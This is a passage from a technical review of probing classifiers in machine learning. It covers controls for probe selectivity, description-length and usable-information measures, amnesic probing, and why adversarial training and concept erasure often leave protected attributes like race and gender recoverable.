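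Pimentel and colleagues object to penalising probes for memorising, since learning a language partly consists of memorising words. Another problem is that a high score on random labels can reflect the representation as well as the probe, because the random task mostly requires word identity, which a representation normally contains. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.5 percent on random tags. That score would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

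Recent studies design the control to rule out a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by 0.28 in AUC on average for one model and 0.26 for the other.

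*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a control classifier that uses only short runs of letters from the text and nothing from the model. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to test whether a model has already seen a benchmark's questions, requires both random labels and the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences between the two sets of questions.

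### Measuring the effort as well as the result

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure of how difficult it is for a probe to predict the labels from the representations. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A confident and correct probe makes the message short, but Bob needs the probe too, so the total must include the bits needed to convey it.

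Their *online code* counts this cost indirectly. Alice sends a first small block of t₁ labels without any compression, which takes t₁ log₂ K bits if there are K possible labels. She and Bob each train the same probe on that block and use it to compress the next one. Then they retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all n labels. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their representations),

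where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. The first block was 0.1 percent of the data, and the blocks then grew. A probe that learns the pattern from few examples starts saving bits early, so the total is small. A probe that has to memorise saves little until late.

Code length revealed an error that accuracy did not. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, a large probe was more accurate on random tags than on real parts of speech, by 96.3 to 93.7 percent. But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

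Code length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy whose upper layers had random weights. Probes for parts of speech were 97.8 percent accurate on the trained model and 95.7 percent on the copy, but the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. For labelling phrases by type, the code lengths were 570 and 1,081 kilobits.

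The online code, like the definition of a latent capability, depends on how many examples it takes to reach a given accuracy. It is probably the most relevant probing measure for an evaluator who wants to know how easily someone could bring out an ability.

### The strongest probe or a limited one?

Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the data-processing inequality. If probing is meant to measure how much information a representation contains, they argue, researchers should use the best probe they can train, however large. Let H(Z) be the uncertainty about the property, and let H_q(Z | h(X)) be the average loss of a probe q that sees the representation. Then

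I(Z; h(X)) ≥ H(Z) − H_q(Z | h(X)).

Every probe gives a lower bound on the information in a model's representations, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so deliberately using a weak probe makes the estimate worse.

They subtract what a simpler representation provides from this estimate and call the difference the *gain*. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same representation in every sentence. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. BERT's representation reduced it to 0.23 bits and fastText's to 0.39, so the gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4 percent of the original uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages tested. At naming the grammatical relation between two words, it did better in all eleven, by at most 12 percent.

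Some of the estimated gains were negative. The true gain cannot be negative, because a probe could in principle compute the fastText representation from BERT's, but no probe trained on a finite dataset does this perfectly. Pimentel and colleagues concede that a perfect probe would only measure facts about language, and they recommend studying how *easily* a probe can extract information.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a way to do so. They first choose a class V of allowed predictors, for instance all linear ones. H_V(Z | X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve when it sees X, and H_V(Z | ∅) is the lowest it can achieve without seeing anything, by always making the same guess. The usable information is the difference:

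I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z | ∅) − H_V(Z | X).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, processing the data can *increase* it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted, encrypted message. Decrypting it adds no mutual information about the enemy's plans, but it greatly increases the information a reader can use.

Suppose a representation consists of two independent fair coin tosses, a and b, each recorded as 0 or 1, and Z is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The best predictor that sees neither toss has an average loss of 1 bit. A linear probe that sees both still has a loss of 1 bit, because neither toss alone is informative about Z and a weighted sum of them doesn't help, so its usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A probe with a hidden layer can compute whether the tosses differ, which reduces its loss to 0 and raises its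 usable information to 1 bit. If a later layer of the model does this computation instead, a linear probe on that layer also has 1 bit of usable information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes more generally that a property encoded in a highly nonlinear form can have high total information but low usable information.

Usable information can also be easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for representations with many dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove that a finite sample gives a good estimate of usable information if V, the set of allowed predictors, is simple enough. For a class of linear predictors, their bound on the error halves when the sample is four times as large.

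Researchers disagree about probe size partly because they are asking different questions. For a privacy auditor, V, the set of allowed probes, should include anything an attacker could plausibly train, so Pimentel and colleagues are right that she should use a strong probe. A property is guarded against V exactly when the probes in V can extract no usable information about it. For a claim about what the model itself can do, V should be closer to what the model's later layers, or a little fine-tuning, could compute, because a strong probe can greatly overstate the model's abilities.

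### Information that the model does not need

Even a simple and selective probe can find a property that doesn't help the model with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by making a property useless and then probing for it. Their models read two sentences and judged whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. From about 393,000 training pairs, the researchers kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since the tense never varied, it could not help a model choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs.

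They then probed both models for tense, using test sentences in the past and present tense. In one design, the probe was right 82.9 percent of the time for the ordinary model and 82.8 percent for the model that had seen only the past tense. Guessing would give 50 percent. Results were similar for whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the word representations the models started with, which other researchers had already trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random starting values, probe accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. Even then, models trained with and without varied tenses scored about the same, and both scored above chance.

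The cleanest result came from an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter *c* into half of the strings at random. Its presence was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe detected it well above chance. Networks with smaller representations kept less of this information, which suggests that models retain irrelevant information partly because they have room for it.

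### Deleting a property to see whether the model uses it

Amnesic probing tests directly whether a model relies on a property. Elazar and colleagues used it on BERT, deleting each property in rounds and training a new linear probe on what was left, until no probe did better than always giving the most common answer. Across six grammatical properties, they found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing it hurt BERT's word predictions, though six is a small sample for measuring a correlation.

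Besides the comparison with random deletion, a second control tested whether the procedure had removed other information along with its target. It gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained the output layer. For fine-grained parts of speech, accuracy returned to 92.7 percent, almost its original level. For grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.8 percent, so the deletion had evidently destroyed other information as well.

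Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the original experiment and compared its deletion method with two more targeted ones. They found that the original method was a bigger problem than the first experiment suggested. The table shows BERT's accuracy after deleting part-of-speech information, in percent. Before deletion, it was 94.1%.

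| Deletion method | Projections applied | Property deleted | Same number of random projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes, as in the original | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 |

BERT represents a word with only 768 numbers, so 765 projections leave little of the representation intact. In this rerun, random deletion did even more damage than targeted deletion, so the original method gave no evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. The same happened with grammatical relations. The two methods that delete less do give such evidence, because they cause a clear drop where random deletion causes almost none. BERT does use part-of-speech information, but removing it causes a loss of 23 to 29 points, far less than the 82 points in the original study.

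These figures are further limited because BERT's input included the word it was predicting, which is why its accuracy started so high. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at 57.0 percent. It fell to 6.0 percent after they deleted part-of-speech information and to 24.7 percent after random deletion. But they again used the original method, so the size of this effect is also doubtful.

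### Answers that a model can recognise but does not give

Probes can also find information that a model fails to express. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared the facts that language models state with those that a probe can read from them. They score every answer to a question and define the model's knowledge of the fact, K, as the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher.

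The score can be *external*, based on the probabilities the model assigns to words, or *internal*, based on its representations. Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores. Two used the probability that the model would produce the answer, and the third used the probability that it would call the answer true when asked. Their internal score came from a linear probe trained to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They say a model has hidden knowledge when the internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score.

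One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. There were two correct candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, such as "BMW", which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. A method got a pair right if it scored the correct answer higher. Scoring answers by how likely the model Gemma was to produce them got three pairs right, asking Gemma whether each answer was true got five, and the probe got all eight.

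The study gave three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model. K was higher for the probe than for the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type, by 40 percent on average. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama. For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This figure fell to 7.2 percent under stricter conditions, which included the model giving the correct answer a probability below 1 percent.

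A probe's success may reflect what the probe learned in training rather than what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on other facts, so it could not simply have memorised the answers to the test questions. It also ranked first some answers the model was very unlikely to give, so it cannot merely have learned to rank likely answers highly. But the comparison with the external scores is not quite even, because only the probe was trained on labelled answers. Some of the gap between them may reflect that training. Asking the model to check an answer gave the best external score throughout, so a better question might close more of the gap.

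The probe shows that the models can recognise more facts than they state, but it does not provide a way to make them state most of those facts. When the models answered by picking the most likely word at each step, they were right 21.2 percent of the time. Using the probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7 percent. The probe reached 32.0 percent when the researchers added the correct answer to the list wherever it was missing, but this requires already knowing the answer.

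### Comparing with a network that learned nothing

An untrained network is the simplest check on claims about what training achieved. Alain and Bengio found that, in a small network for reading handwritten digits, layers with random weights cut the probes' error from 8 to 2 percent, so a probe's success may not be a result of training. Glocker and colleagues' controls with chest X-rays led to the same caution about probes for race.

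*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports that linear probes could read chemical properties from the representations of a network trained to design molecules. The researchers then ran the same 32,054 molecules through a network with the same architecture but random weights. For drug-likeness, the probe scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one. The scores differed by no more than 0.036 for any property, and the untrained network did slightly better for molecular size and weight.

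Only the trained network could design good molecules that chemists could make, so training had clearly taught it something. The probes did not detect this ability; they would have given nearly the same reading for a network without it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this check into a statistical test. It compares probes on BERT with probes on 100 copies of the model with random weights, to test whether the trained model's score is clearly outside the range of the copies' scores. The trained model sometimes passes. In an experiment on how models represent places, the random networks contained much of the spatial structure, but the trained model's last layers scored far above them.

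The problem also affects methods that look for features without choosing a property first. Sparse autoencoders break a representation down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers often have a language model describe each feature and score how well the description predicts when the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found broadly similar scores for trained and randomised models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A control that fed the model random noise instead of words scored near chance.

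Other tests do separate the two. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for meaningful features in individual dimensions of three language models, then repeated the search on untrained copies. In two of the copies, none of 175 candidates reached the required score, and in the third 11 did. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that dictionaries with some parameters frozen instead of trained scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. But the frozen dictionaries did much worse when researchers used the features to change how a model completes a sentence. As with amnesic probing, researchers found a difference by intervening in the model that they had missed when only reading from it.

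### What a claim of capability requires

How much checking a probe result needs depends on the claim it is supposed to support.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Someone could extract the property | A strong probe that succeeds on new people or new sources of data |
| The property is easy to read | A stated class of probes, with a short code length or high selectivity |
| Training on this task put it there | A clear lead over an untrained network and over the model that training started from |
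| The model uses it | Deleting it does more damage than random deletion, and restoring it repairs the damage |
| The model has a latent capability | The model performs the task after little fine-tuning, and a network trained from scratch needs far more |

For a simple label such as dialect, a successful probe is already a working detector. An evaluator can get most of the evidence for a latent capability by training the same probe on an untrained network's representations and comparing how many examples the two probes need. For tasks with many steps, such as designing a molecule, probe results can at most suggest where to look, so the evaluator has to get the model to perform the task.

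Failed probes are harder to interpret. Ravichander and colleagues think a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one, while *Excess Separability* calls it weak evidence of absence. These assessments apply to different claims. If no probe can find dialect in the representation that the output layer receives, the output layer is unlikely to be using it. But a failed linear probe shows only that dialect is not linearly readable at that layer. A larger probe or an earlier layer may still reveal it, as happened with identity when Song and Shmatikov looked again at the gender classifiers they had trained to hide it.

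## Why does adversarial training often leave protected attributes recoverable?

Developers who want a model to ignore race or gender can train it against an adversary, a second classifier that learns to predict the attribute from the model's representation. If the adversary does no better than chance, the attribute seems to be gone. But since 2018, several groups have trained a new classifier on such representations and recovered the attribute, though how much they recovered varied widely.

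### How the training works

The sentiment classifier of Elazar and Goldberg has an encoder h and an output layer c. Adversarial training adds an adversary, adv, which receives the same representation h(x) and predicts the protected attribute z, such as the writer's race. If L is the cross-entropy loss and y the correct mood, then

- the adversary minimises L(adv(h(x)), z), and
- the encoder and output layer minimise L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(adv(h(x)), z).

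The minus sign makes the encoder's loss fall when the adversary does badly, and the weight λ sets how much this counts compared with the main task.

Programmers usually implement this with a gradient-reversal layer, which Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) introduced in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary and passes representations forward unchanged. Training then works backwards through the network and computes a gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight grows. On the way back, the layer multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ. The adversary's weights therefore move to reduce its error, while the encoder's weights move to increase it. With a learning rate μ, each step changes an encoder weight θ to

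θ − μ (∂L_task/∂θ − λ ∂L_adv/∂θ).

Suppose one weight helps detect a word that signals both mood and dialect. Raising it lowers the task loss at a rate of 0.3 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.5. Without an adversary, training raises the weight. With λ = 1, the bracket is −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, so training lowers the weight and gives up some accuracy on mood. With λ = 0.5, the bracket is −0.3 + 0.25 = −0.05, and training still raises the weight, but more slowly.

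Ganin and Lempitsky used adversarial training to make a classifier trained on one kind of image, such as computer-generated pictures, work on another. Their adversary predicted which kind an image belonged to, and they could judge success by the classifier's accuracy on the new images. Developers who use the method to hide race can't rely on this check, because a classifier can be accurate while its representations still reveal race.

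### A new probe on the same tweets

Elazar and Goldberg tested the method on two collections of tweets. One has the dialect labels that stand in for race, and they trained on 166,000 of its tweets. The other contains tweets by 436 people whose gender and age group researchers had determined mainly from LinkedIn profiles. Besides mood, the models predicted whether a tweet had mentioned another user, after Elazar and Goldberg deleted the user names. The data were balanced, so a random guess at any label would be right 50 percent of the time, and knowing the task label did not help to guess the attribute.

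After adversarial training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a new probe on the same tweets, with the same design as the adversary. The table gives accuracy in percent, with and without an adversary.

| Task | Attribute | Task accuracy, without | Task accuracy, with | Probe, without | Probe, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | Race | 67.4 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 81.2 | 81.5 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
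| Mention | Gender | 77.5 | 75.6 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 74.7 | 72.5 | 59.4 | 57.3 |

The adversary's final accuracy was within four points of 50 percent in all four cases. Training removed some information. The probe's accuracy fell from 14.5 to 6.0 points above chance for mood and race, but only from 10.1 to 8.5 for gender.

One possible explanation is overfitting, in which the encoder hides the attribute in the training tweets but not in others. Elazar and Goldberg ruled this out by training and testing probes on the training tweets alone, where the probes still reached 58.1 to 64.3 percent accuracy. For mood and race, the probe did even better, at 59.7 percent, on 166,000 tweets that were not used in the adversarial training.

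Stronger adversaries helped somewhat. A larger hidden layer did not help with race, but it cut the probe's accuracy on gender to 55.4 percent and on age to 54.3 percent, each at a different size. Raising λ to 5 cut accuracy on age to 53.2 percent, but it also reduced the mood classifier to chance on its own task. Using five adversaries with different starting weights cut accuracy on race the most, to 54.8 percent. With ten, the classifier never learned its main task. When the researchers correlated race with mood in the training data, the probe reached 73.5 percent without an adversary, 60.6 percent with one and 58.6 percent with five.

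Encoders shared for general use can leak much more. Probes on DeepMoji, which its makers advertise as a good encoder for mood and sarcasm, predicted race (84.7 percent), gender (67.2 percent) and age (67.1 percent).

Some of the leakage may come from rare words. The researchers repeated the mood and race experiment ten times with different random starts and found 946 tweets that at least nine of the ten probes labelled the same way. These tweets contained rarer words than the tweets on which the probes split evenly. A rare word appears only a few times in training, so few updates can remove its link to one group from the encoder's representations.

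### Gender and age in other collections

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) examined whether these leaks extend beyond the original tweets. They repeated the gender and age experiments and tested the probes on 10,000 tweets by people not in the training data. They then applied the same probes, without retraining, to texts from other collections. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent.

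| Test texts | Age, no adversary | Age, adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New authors, same collection | 67.9 | 53.5 | 56.8 | 53.7 |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | not tested | not tested | 50.9 | 52.6 |
| Another Twitter collection | not tested | not tested | 51.6 | 50.7 |
| Blogs | 50.6 | 55.1 | 50.9 | 50.0 |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 49.3 |
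| Other social media | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 48.3 |

In most of the other collections, the probes did little better than guessing, even for the model trained without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes relied on patterns specific to one sample, which would not bias the model's decisions elsewhere. They also asked 28 people to judge the writer's gender from the tweets that the probes had classified most confidently, and the ratings for men and women did not differ significantly.

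This is a serious objection to treating any score above 50 percent as proof of bias, but the results for new authors in the same collection don't fit the objection well. Without an adversary, the probe predicted age correctly for 67.9 percent of tweets by authors who were not in its training data, so it had learned something that held across authors, if not across collections. All the probes were also trained on a single collection. Someone with labelled hotel reviews could train a new probe on them, which might do better.

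Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, the attribute that leaked most in the original study. The race labels derive partly from the words in the tweets, so a race probe may well carry over to new text better than a gender probe. Barrett and colleagues also call their results "orthogonal" to Elazar and Goldberg's main finding that adversarial training does not always remove bias. Elazar and Goldberg compared the adversary with a new probe on the same tweets, so their warning about trusting the adversary holds even if the patterns are specific to those tweets.

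### Is 56 percent negligible?

A probe that is right 56 percent of the time is almost useless for judging a single tweet, but most people write more than one. Suppose someone runs the probe on 101 tweets by the same author and goes with the majority. If each label is correct with probability 0.56, independently of the others, the chance that at least 51 are correct is

Σₖ₌₅₁¹⁰¹ C(101, k) × 0.56ᵏ × 0.44¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.89,

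where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k tweets from 101. At 59.7 percent per tweet, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time.

However, the errors are probably not independent, because one person's tweets share subjects, spelling and slang. If the probe is right about 70 percent of the tweets by half of the authors, and 42 percent of the tweets by the other half, who write less like the rest of their group, the average is still 56 percent. But the majority vote is right for nearly all of the first half and only about 5 percent of the second, which is 53 percent of authors overall. That is worse than using a single tweet, and collecting more tweets would not help.

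An attacker doesn't have to count every tweet equally. Of the 946 tweets on which at least nine of Elazar and Goldberg's probes agreed, they labeled 776 (82 percent) correctly. An attacker who ignored doubtful tweets might therefore do much better than 56 percent, though these probes used ten separately trained encoders and an outsider would normally have only one. Privacy auditors should measure accuracy per author, on people absent from the probe's training data.

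### Why an adversary at chance proves little

The adversary is a single classifier, trained while the encoder keeps changing. Ganin and Lempitsky note that the adversary's loss is a good measure of how much two groups' representations differ only if the adversary is the best possible classifier for the current encoder. In practice, it has learned mostly from earlier versions of the encoder.

In an extreme case, a representation might contain a number that is +1 for African American English and −1 for Standard American English. The adversary learns to classify positive numbers as African American English. The encoder's next updates flip the sign, so the adversary is always wrong until it relearns the rule, and then the sign flips again. Averaged over training, the adversary is right half the time, but the number always identifies the dialect perfectly, so a probe trained on the frozen encoder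 would never be wrong.

*Domain Adversarial Training* (Acuna, Law and colleagues, 2022) showed mathematically that the method can fail to converge. The paper treats the encoder, output layer and adversary as players in a game, each with its own loss. At a local equilibrium, no player can reduce its loss by slightly changing its own weights. Ordinary training with gradient reversal can lose its guarantee of reaching a nearby equilibrium if the learning rate isn't kept below a limit.

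A game with one number per player shows why. The encoder chooses x to minimise V = xy + 0.05x² − 0.05y², and the adversary chooses y to maximise it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. Each training step changes x to x − μ(y + 0.1x) and y to y + μ(x − 0.1y), which multiplies x² + y² by

(1 − 0.1μ)² + μ².

This factor is 0.99 for μ = 0.1, so the players slowly approach the equilibrium, but 1.15 for μ = 0.5, so they circle it at a growing distance. Acuna and colleagues found that more accurate methods of taking each step made training much more stable, but they measured accuracy on new kinds of images, not leakage.

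An adversary can also fail to predict a protected attribute because it was trained badly, even though the attribute is still recoverable. In *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018) studied a model that encodes a review and rewrites it in a different mood, using an adversary to remove the original mood from the representation. They then trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, to predict the original mood from the representation. The table gives accuracy in percent.

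| λ | Adversary, in training | New classifier, on test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5 | 93.8 |
| 0.01 | 75.5 | 91.3 |
| 0.1 | 57.6 | 94.5 |
| 1 | 52.8 | 86.1 |
| 10 | 51.9 | 85.2 |

At λ = 0.1, the adversary did not do much better than guessing, but the new classifier did as well as it had without adversarial training. The gap between the two is far larger than Elazar and Goldberg's, perhaps because the encoder has to retain enough of each review to rebuild it.

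Even a well-trained adversary tests only whether classifiers of its own kind can recover the protected attribute. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) examined three adversarial methods on Adult, a standard dataset in fairness research. With one method, classifiers of the kind used in training predicted the protected attribute with 50.0 percent accuracy, but others reached 85.2 percent after simple preprocessing of the representations. With another method, a larger network raised accuracy from 72.1 to 84.6 percent.

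Balunović and colleagues also showed that adversarial training can fail when a perfect solution exists. They placed two groups of points on a plane, one above the horizontal axis and one below. An encoder could make the groups indistinguishable and keep the main task easy by reversing the sign of both coordinates for one group. In 100 runs from different random starts, adversarial training rarely hid group membership completely.

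More training would not necessarily fix this. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, analysed a simplified linear model where the task and the attribute are correlated. They proved that the adversary can have exactly the same accuracy whether the encoder keeps the attribute or removes it. Under further assumptions, the encoder that keeps the attribute even scores better on the training objective, because the attribute helps separate the hardest cases in the main task.

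### Fairer decisions from leaky representations

A developer may care less about whether race is recoverable than about whether the model treats people equally. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) measured both in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*. They used the same source of dialect-labelled tweets, but in their training data 80 percent of the African American English tweets were happy and 80 percent of the Standard American English tweets were sad. The test data were balanced. They left DeepMoji unchanged and trained new layers on top of it as the classifier. They also tried "diverse adversaries", which are several adversaries penalized for learning similar features.

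| Training | Mood accuracy | Race from hidden layer | Race from output | Gap between dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6 | 85.6 | 70.1 | 31.8 |
| One adversary | 74.3 | 84.3 | 61.5 | 13.0 |
| Diverse adversaries | 74.5 | 84.5 | 61.1 | 8.4 |

The first three columns of figures are percentages, and the last is the gap, in percentage points, between the two dialects' true positive rates (the share of positive-class tweets the classifier recognises). Adversarial training cut this gap by well over half and made the classifier more accurate on the balanced test, but a linear probe could still predict race from the hidden layer almost as well as before. Han and colleagues say that none of the methods gives meaningful privacy, partly because DeepMoji stayed fixed.

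Adversarial training does not always improve fairness, though. Kumar and colleagues measured how far models still used the attribute afterward. In cases where the usual correlation between task and attribute breaks down, they compared the model's accuracy with that of a "clean" classifier, trained so that it could not exploit the correlation. If the model scores 60 percent and the clean classifier scores 80, the model's "spuriousness score" is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25. On two tweet datasets, adversarial training did not significantly reduce this score. On a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, it lowered the score but left it well above zero, and when the researchers began with a clean classifier, adversarial training made it start using the unwanted feature.

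One group fine-tuned a whole language model, while Han and colleagues trained only a few layers on a fixed encoder. The two groups also measured bias differently. Either difference could explain why their results on tweets disagree.

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough (2018)* reports that adversarial training on photographs gave better trade-offs between leakage and performance than any alternative tested. In activity recognition, the gender leakage score was 76.9 for the original model, 75.7 when the researchers blacked out faces, and 57.5 after adversarial training on balanced data.

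More recent work also warns against trusting the adversary. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability (2026)* reports that adversarial training gradually weakened the adversary, but a simple linear classifier trained afterwards still recovered considerable information about the attributes. *TEMPER (2026)*, which proposes a way to remove gender and ethnicity from stored face-recognition data, raises a different problem. Someone who already has a labelled record of a person can match it to that person's new record and copy the label. As long as the system can recognise faces, removal can protect only people the attacker has not seen before.

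### Chest X-rays at new hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether adversarial training and other methods make medical models fairer. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston collection, covering four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes and six training methods, two of them adversarial. For each model, they measured how well a linear probe could predict the attribute and how much error rates differed between groups, which they call the fairness gap.

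The more readable age or race was in a model, the larger its fairness gap tended to be. Among models that judge whether a scan is normal, the correlation between how readable age was and the fairness gap between age groups was 0.82. Among models that detect fluid around the lungs, the corresponding correlation for race was 0.71. This does not prove that the models used the attribute, since differences in training could affect both readability and the fairness gap.

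On new scans from the same source, adversarial training and some of the other methods closed fairness gaps with little loss of diagnostic accuracy. But when the fairer models predicted whether a scan was normal, the reliability of their probabilities varied more across groups.

Fairness often failed to carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between fairness in the Boston data and fairness elsewhere for 16 combinations of task and attribute. The correlation was 0.98 when the task was detecting fluid around the lungs and the attribute was age. It was −0.50 for collapsed lungs with sex and race combined, so the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five combinations and only weakly positive in three more.

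Even so, models trained with DANN, a standard adversarial method, had the smallest average fairness gap outside Boston. For each training method, Yang and colleagues took the model with the smallest gap in Boston and tested it in 42 settings elsewhere. When they chose among all the models, selecting those whose representations revealed least about the attribute worked better than selecting those that were fairest in Boston. A representation can therefore be useful for fairness even if the attribute can still be recovered from it. The evidence is thinner for race than for age or sex, because only one of the five outside collections recorded patients' race.

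The linear probe is also a weak test of privacy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing (2026)* found that nonlinear probes could still recover information from chest X-ray representations after concept erasure. *Vectors Are Not Neutral (2026)* examined adversarial training in language models that summarise text. The training made patients' recorded gender harder to read from the targeted vector, with summaries of comparable quality. But the adversary was a two-layer network and the final test was only linear, so a stronger probe might have recovered more. In that study, success also depended on which vector and attribute the researchers examined.

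### How general is the failure?

The adversary's score has been unreliable evidence that a protected attribute was removed in every kind of data where researchers have checked it against a new probe, including tweets, reviews and tabular records. The causes are general, so newer models will probably have the same problem. How much information will remain in any given case is much less clear. The best result for race in the balanced mood experiment was 54.8 percent, and the worst on Adult was 85.2 percent.

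Leakage seems likely to be worst when developers leave a pretrained encoder unchanged or when the task requires the model to keep most of the information in its input. Correlation between the task and the attribute also makes removal harder, because accurate task predictions then contain some information about the attribute. None of the studies varied all of these factors together, so which matters most is uncertain.

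To check privacy, a developer should freeze the encoder, train several new probes on it, including some larger than the adversary and some of a different kind, and test them on new people. If the aim is equal treatment, the model's error rates for each group, measured at the hospital or company that will use it, are more informative than any probe score.

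## What does concept erasure guarantee?

Concept erasure alters representations after a model has computed them. Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee, which adversarial training lacks, that limits how well an attribute can be predicted from the altered representations. Each guarantee covers only certain predictors and a certain measure of success, so the attribute may still be easy to recover in another way.

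### Taking a gender direction out of word vectors

Earlier language systems represented each word by a fixed vector, a list of numbers learned from the words that often appear near it. These vectors also encoded stereotypes. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) takes its title from an analogy completed using one set of these vectors.

Their remedy starts by finding a gender direction. They subtracted the vector for "she" from the vector for "he", did the same for nine other pairs, and took the main direction that the ten differences share. Call it g, with length 1. Every word that is not gendered by definition then loses its component along g:

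w′ = w − (w · g) g.

If g is (1, 0) and "nurse" is (−0.4, 0.9), removing the component along g changes "nurse" to (0, 0.9). The method also adjusts pairs such as "he" and "she" so that each neutral word is equally close to both. Neutral words such as "nurse" then have no bias, if bias is defined as a component along g.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for gender elsewhere in the vectors. They took the 500 words that leaned most towards "he" before the change and the 500 that leaned most towards "she", and had an algorithm sort the altered vectors into two clusters without labels. The clusters matched the original lean for 92.5 percent of the words, compared with 99.9 percent before the change. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 strongly gendered words correctly predicted the original lean of 88.9 percent of 4,000 others, down from 98.3 percent.

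The projection removes one number per word, but other numbers are correlated with it. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", which were also closer to "she" before the projection. Gonen and Goldberg tested only strongly gendered words, so the classifier's accuracy over the whole vocabulary would probably be lower. They found the same problem with a second method, which trains new vectors so that gender is concentrated in the last number, then drops that number. The classifier was still correct for 96.5 percent of words, compared with 98.7 percent using ordinary vectors.

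### Projecting until linear probes fail

If one direction is not enough, a developer can keep going. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, the deletion method behind amnesic probing. It learns the directions from data:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the representations. For a property with two values, its weights form a single vector w.
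2. Replace every representation x with x − (w · x / w · w) w. The classifier now gives the same score to every input.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered representations.
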